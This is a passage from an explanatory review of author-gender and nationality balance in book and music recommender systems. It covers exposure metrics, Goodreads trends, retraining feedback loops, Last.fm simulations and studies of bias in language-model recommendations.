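For a general bookshop, calibration is the easiest of these to defend as a default, because without overriding what people read, it corrects distortions that the algorithm adds. A site that aims to counter inequality in publishing needs a different target and should expect to lose more accuracy.

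### Share of the list and share of attention

All these targets count books, but readers pay more attention to some places on a list than to others, so an author can be on the list and still go unseen. Ekstrand, Das and colleagues (2021), in a survey of fairness in search and recommendation, observe that these systems pose special problems for ideas of fairness developed for other kinds of machine learning. In lending, for example, an applicant is either accepted or rejected, so there is no position on a list to consider.

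Exposure accounts for this by weighting each place according to the attention it is likely to receive. Suppose everyone looks at the first book, and four in five of those who look at any book go on to the next. The weights for the first six places are then 1, 0.8, 0.64, 0.51, 0.41 and 0.33. If three books by men come first and three by women follow, women have 50% of the places but only 34% of the exposure. If the two alternate, starting with a book by a man, women have 44%. GreedyEQ can produce alternating lists like this, so women may get less than half the attention even when they wrote half the books.

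Exposure can also show how evenly a site treats individual authors. If two books suit a reader equally well, a fixed order gives one a weight of 1 and the other 0.8 on every visit. Swapping them at random gives each an average of 0.9. Ekstrand later worked with Fernando Diaz and others on expected exposure, a measure that averages over repeated rankings. Adding up each author's exposure across all readers would also reveal a recommender that reached an equal balance by showing everyone the same few women.

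The results depend on assumptions about how readers look through the list. If only half the readers who look at one book go on to the next, women's exposure in the list that starts with three men falls from 34% to 11%. Ekstrand and Amifa Raj compared fair-ranking metrics, including ones that make such assumptions, and in 2024 they published work on provider fairness in grid layouts. Bookshops often show covers in rows and columns, where a reader may look across, down or straight at a striking cover, so a book's rank alone doesn't reliably predict how many people see it.

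## Do the findings hold over time and in other settings?

Ekstrand and Kluver's Goodreads figures combine what people read in 2007 with what they read in 2017. Vaez Barenji and colleagues split the same data by date to see whether the balance had changed.

### Goodreads over ten years

They divided the data into two-month test periods, starting in January 2009. For each period, they trained recommenders on data from the previous two years and generated 100 recommendations for every reader who was active in both the training and test periods. They used three collaborative filters from the earlier study: item-based nearest neighbours, matrix factorisation fitted by alternating least squares, and BPR. A fourth recommender, the baseline, gave everyone the most popular books.

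Among interactions with books whose author's gender was known, the monthly share going to books by women rose from about 30% in the early years to just over 50% by 2011, then stayed fairly steady until 2017. In the preprint, Ekstrand and colleagues reported 48.2% for the whole period. That figure is close to the later level, probably because the site was much busier by then, so it doesn't show how much lower the share was in the early years.

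The share of women rose in all the recommendations, but at different speeds. Item-based lists had the highest share and the steadiest rise, while BPR's share changed less. The most-popular list started with the lowest share and rose slowly until a sharp jump near the end. Item-based lists also had the most women in the preprint's Goodreads results, so that part of the ranking holds up over time. However, the gaps between algorithms change, so a comparison made in one year may not apply in another.

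Part of the delay comes from the training data. If women's share of interactions rises by five percentage points a year, their average share over the previous two years is about five points below the current level. An auditor could mistake this lag for a bias against women.

Goodreads introduced algorithmic recommendations in 2011 for readers who had rated at least 20 books. Until then, its recommendations had come from other users. Vaez Barenji and colleagues found no clear change in author gender, genre diversity or accuracy that they could link to the launch. Women's share of interactions had already reached about half by then, so the new system can't explain most of the earlier rise.

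This doesn't show that recommendations had no effect on what people read. Algorithmic recommendations are less prominent on Goodreads than on many sites, and the researchers didn't know which method Goodreads used. They also had no comparison group of readers without the new system, so they couldn't separate its effect from other changes at the time.

The cause of the earlier rise is also unknown. More women may have joined, existing members may have changed what they read, or the popular genres may have shifted. Researchers collected the data in 2017 or 2018 from public profiles that still existed, so the early months include only members who had kept their accounts. The study measured only the average balance of the lists, so it doesn't show whether the link between an individual's history and recommendations changed over the decade.

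### How retraining can change the balance

In the original book experiments, the researchers trained each recommender once. A working site retrains its recommender on what people choose, and those choices depend partly on earlier recommendations. This feedback loop could enlarge or shrink an imbalance.

The 2018 regression of list balance on profile balance gives a rough idea of how. Suppose readers choose from their lists without regard to gender, and the intercept b and slope s stay the same. Each reader's balance then drifts towards the balance of their lists and stops when the two are equal. If x is the log-odds at that point:

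x = b + s × x, so x = b / (1 − s)

When the slope is between 0 and 1, all readers drift towards the same balance and become more alike. When it is above 1, they drift away from that balance, so the differences between them grow.

The item-based results on Amazon with implicit feedback (b = 0.094, s = 0.863) give a long-run prediction of 0.69 in log-odds, or about 67% women. If b had been −0.094, the prediction would have been 33%, so a small error in a one-time measurement can reverse it.

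The drift would also be slow. If 20 of a reader's 100 books are by women and the reader adds ten from a list where 25% are by women, the share rises only to about 20.5%. In practice, readers find books elsewhere too, and each round of retraining can change both b and s. Researchers have to simulate many rounds or observe real users to study the loop properly.

### Evidence from music

Music researchers have tested these loops more directly. They start from a larger imbalance than book researchers do, since most recorded artists are men.

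Shakespeare, Porcaro and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring Artist Gender Bias in Music Recommendation*, used two collections of listening histories from the music site Last.fm. They took artists' genders from the open database MusicBrainz and classified each band by the gender of the majority of its members. Women made up 17% to 18% of the artists whose gender the researchers could identify.

They measured how much each gender's share changed from listening to recommendations, as a percentage of its share of listening. For example, if women account for 20% of listening and 15% of recommendations, the change is −25% for women and about +6% for men. Every recommender they tested increased men's share, and a list of the most popular artists increased it most. But when listeners' histories were more than 60% women, their recommendations had an even larger share of women. This group included only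 100 people in one collection and 400 in the other.

This tilt is stronger than in the book results, where the average balance of most lists was close to that of the profiles. But the music test was narrower, because the personalised recommenders chose five artists from ten that the listener had already played and that the researchers had removed from the training data. The test therefore shows which familiar artists a recommender ranks highly, but shows little about which new artists it would introduce.

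In *Break the Loop*, Ferraro, Serra and Bauer (2021) used the same two collections but kept only solo artists. With matrix factorisation on the larger collection, women made up 25.44% of recommended artists, compared with 25.26% of listening. This agrees with the preprint's implicit-feedback results for the same type of algorithm on books.

The two music studies probably disagree partly because they treat bands differently. In both of Shakespeare and colleagues' data sets, the five most-played male acts are all groups, including Radiohead and the Beatles, while the five most-played female acts are all solo artists. Leaving out bands therefore removes the most popular male acts. In the solo-artist version of the larger collection, women made up 32% of the most popular artists, well above their share of listening.

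Women still appeared much lower than men in the personalised lists. On the larger collection, the first woman appeared in about eighth place on average, and the first man between first and second. Ferraro and colleagues correctly conclude that men and women do not get balanced exposure, but the figures do not show that the algorithm pushes women down each person's list.

Differences between listeners can produce a similar gap. Suppose half of all listeners get long lists with 45% women and the other half get long lists with 5%, both in random order. Women then make up 25% of recommendations overall. On average, the first woman appears after about one man in the first group and after 19 in the second, which averages to ten across all listeners. If everyone's list had 25% women, she would appear after an average of three men.

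#### Simulating the loop

Ferraro and his co-authors also interviewed nine musicians, seven of them men. All agreed that platforms should promote music by women, though they generally opposed steering listeners towards particular styles. One suggested making the change gradually so that listeners wouldn't leave.

The researchers then simulated 20 rounds in which every listener played all ten recommended artists and the recommender retrained on the result. They re-ranked each list by moving every male artist down a fixed number of places. Moving men down seven places raised women's share of recommendations almost two percentage points above their original share of listening, and reduced accuracy by 4.9% on average. Moving them down 20 places raised it by more than six points but reduced accuracy by 15%. As the recommender retrained, it suggested more women by itself, so the re-ranker had to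 move fewer artists in later rounds.

The simulation assumed that people play everything a site recommends. Ferraro, Ekstrand and Bauer (2024), in *It’s Not You, It’s Me*, tested four types of simulated listener on newer Last.fm data, with 78,021 users and 187,471 artists, 22% of them women:

- The first type plays all ten recommended artists.
- The second plays each one with a probability of 50%.
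- The third goes down the list, plays each artist with a probability of 50%, and has a 30% chance of stopping after each one.
- The fourth behaves like the third but is 10% more likely to play men.

Over five rounds of retraining, the balance of the recommendations depended heavily on the re-ranking method and little on the type of listener. The researchers conclude that the algorithm matters more than users' behaviour.

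The simulation's design explains some of this result. Re-ranking changes the measured lists directly, whereas listeners' choices affect them only through retraining. Each simulated listener adds at most ten artists per round to an existing history and plays only what the system recommends. A 10% preference for men is also mild, and the researchers plan to test listeners with stronger biases.

The 2024 study also found that moving the first woman to the top improved women's exposure more than FA\*IR, a more sophisticated re-ranking method. FA\*IR moves women up only when their number is statistically significantly below a target, here 50%, and in short lists the shortfall is rarely significant. With a 5% significance threshold, for example, two women in a list of ten would be enough to pass the test. But FA\*IR did close another gap. Without re-ranking, recommendations of women were concentrated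 on a smaller fraction of artists than recommendations of men.

The best evidence about real users comes from a field study at Spotify by Epps-Darling and colleagues. As Ferraro, Ekstrand and Bauer describe it, recommending a larger share of tracks by women led to a continuing increase in women's share of the tracks people played without the recommender. This suggests that recommendations can affect people's wider listening habits. The finding may not apply equally to books, because reading an unfamiliar novel takes much longer than trying an unfamiliar song.

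### Authors' nationality and books' themes

A recommender can favour a group without any data on who belongs to it, for example by favouring popular books. Daniil, Cuper and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Author Bias in Book Recommendation*, tested this with authors' nationality. They linked BookCrossing authors to VIAF, as the gender study did, and then to Wikidata, which lists many authors' citizenship.

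They followed earlier researchers in removing entries without a rating value, books with fewer than five ratings, and readers with fewer than five or more than 200. This common clean-up greatly increased the share of American authors:

| | Full data | After removals |
|---|---|---|
| Books by US citizens | about 36% | 68.5% |
| Ratings of books by US citizens | 55.3% | 74.4% |

Six of nine collaborative filters trained on the reduced data recommended a larger share of American books than readers' profiles contained. The same six recommended books that were more popular on average than those in the profiles. Daniil and colleagues conclude that popularity bias, the tendency to recommend already popular items too often, caused the higher share of American books. Finding both patterns in the same algorithms is good evidence for this, but a direct test would compare how often recommenders suggest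 American books and equally popular books from other countries.

Popularity may also explain why the gender results for BookCrossing were milder. In the preprint, women's share of BookCrossing interactions was only five percentage points above their share of titles. For Americans in the full data the difference is 19 points, so popularity bias has much more to amplify. Some of that difference may reflect missing data, since Wikidata is more likely to cover well-known authors.

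Kalra and Daniil (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, studied themes instead of authors. They used software to sort 5,229 BookCrossing books into 25 themes based on their descriptions, then compared readers' histories with lists of ten recommendations. Themes that were already popular, such as vampire fantasy, tended to make up a larger share of the recommendations than of the data. "Specialist" readers had an average of 3.4 themes in their histories and 6.8 in their recommendations. For "generalists," the averages were 10.2 and 7.2.

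Kalra and Daniil interpret this as recommenders making readers more alike. The evidence is convincing for specialists, whose main themes were often replaced by more popular ones. For generalists, the length of the list could explain the drop, because ten books with one theme each can't cover more than ten themes. In this catalogue, the largest fifth of the themes account for about 52% of the books. If books are spread evenly across the themes in that fifth, and evenly across the rest, ten books picked at random would cover between seven and eight themes, slightly more than generalists received.

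Neither study measured author gender, but the results for specialists matter for the genre explanation of propagation. A recommender that moves readers away from their usual themes may also change the balance of male and female authors in their lists, even if gender itself has no effect.

### Language models

Large language models can recommend books from a written request, without learning from a site's ratings, but no published study appears to have measured the gender of the authors they recommend. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Fairness in LLM-Based Recommender Systems*, found that researchers rarely study social bias towards item providers. One reason they give is that data on providers' personal traits are seldom available. *Unveiling and Mitigating Bias in Large Language Model Recommendations* (2024) covers books but examines how recommended genres vary with the reader's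 traits.

The closest evidence comes from other kinds of writing. In *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2026) had three models repeatedly choose 10 posts from sets of 100. The posts came from 1,000 users of X (formerly Twitter) who had reported their gender in a survey. Given only the text, Claude and Gemini chose men's posts disproportionately often, while GPT-4o Mini slightly favoured women's. When the prompt asked for controversial posts, the average bias towards men reached 11.5 percentage points.

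Topic, length and tone explained part of the gender difference, but some of it remained for all three models after the researchers controlled for these factors. Telling the models the authors' gender and other traits had little further effect.

Studies of academic papers have had conflicting results. In *Who Gets Cited?* (2025), GPT-4o chose references by men disproportionately often, even when men weren't the majority of the candidates, while two Claude models tended to choose whichever gender was in the majority. *Who Gets Recommended?* (2025) found no significant difference between the gender balance of recommended authors and that of real scholars. Because these results vary so much by model and task, they can't be used to predict the balance of men and women in a language model's book recommendations.
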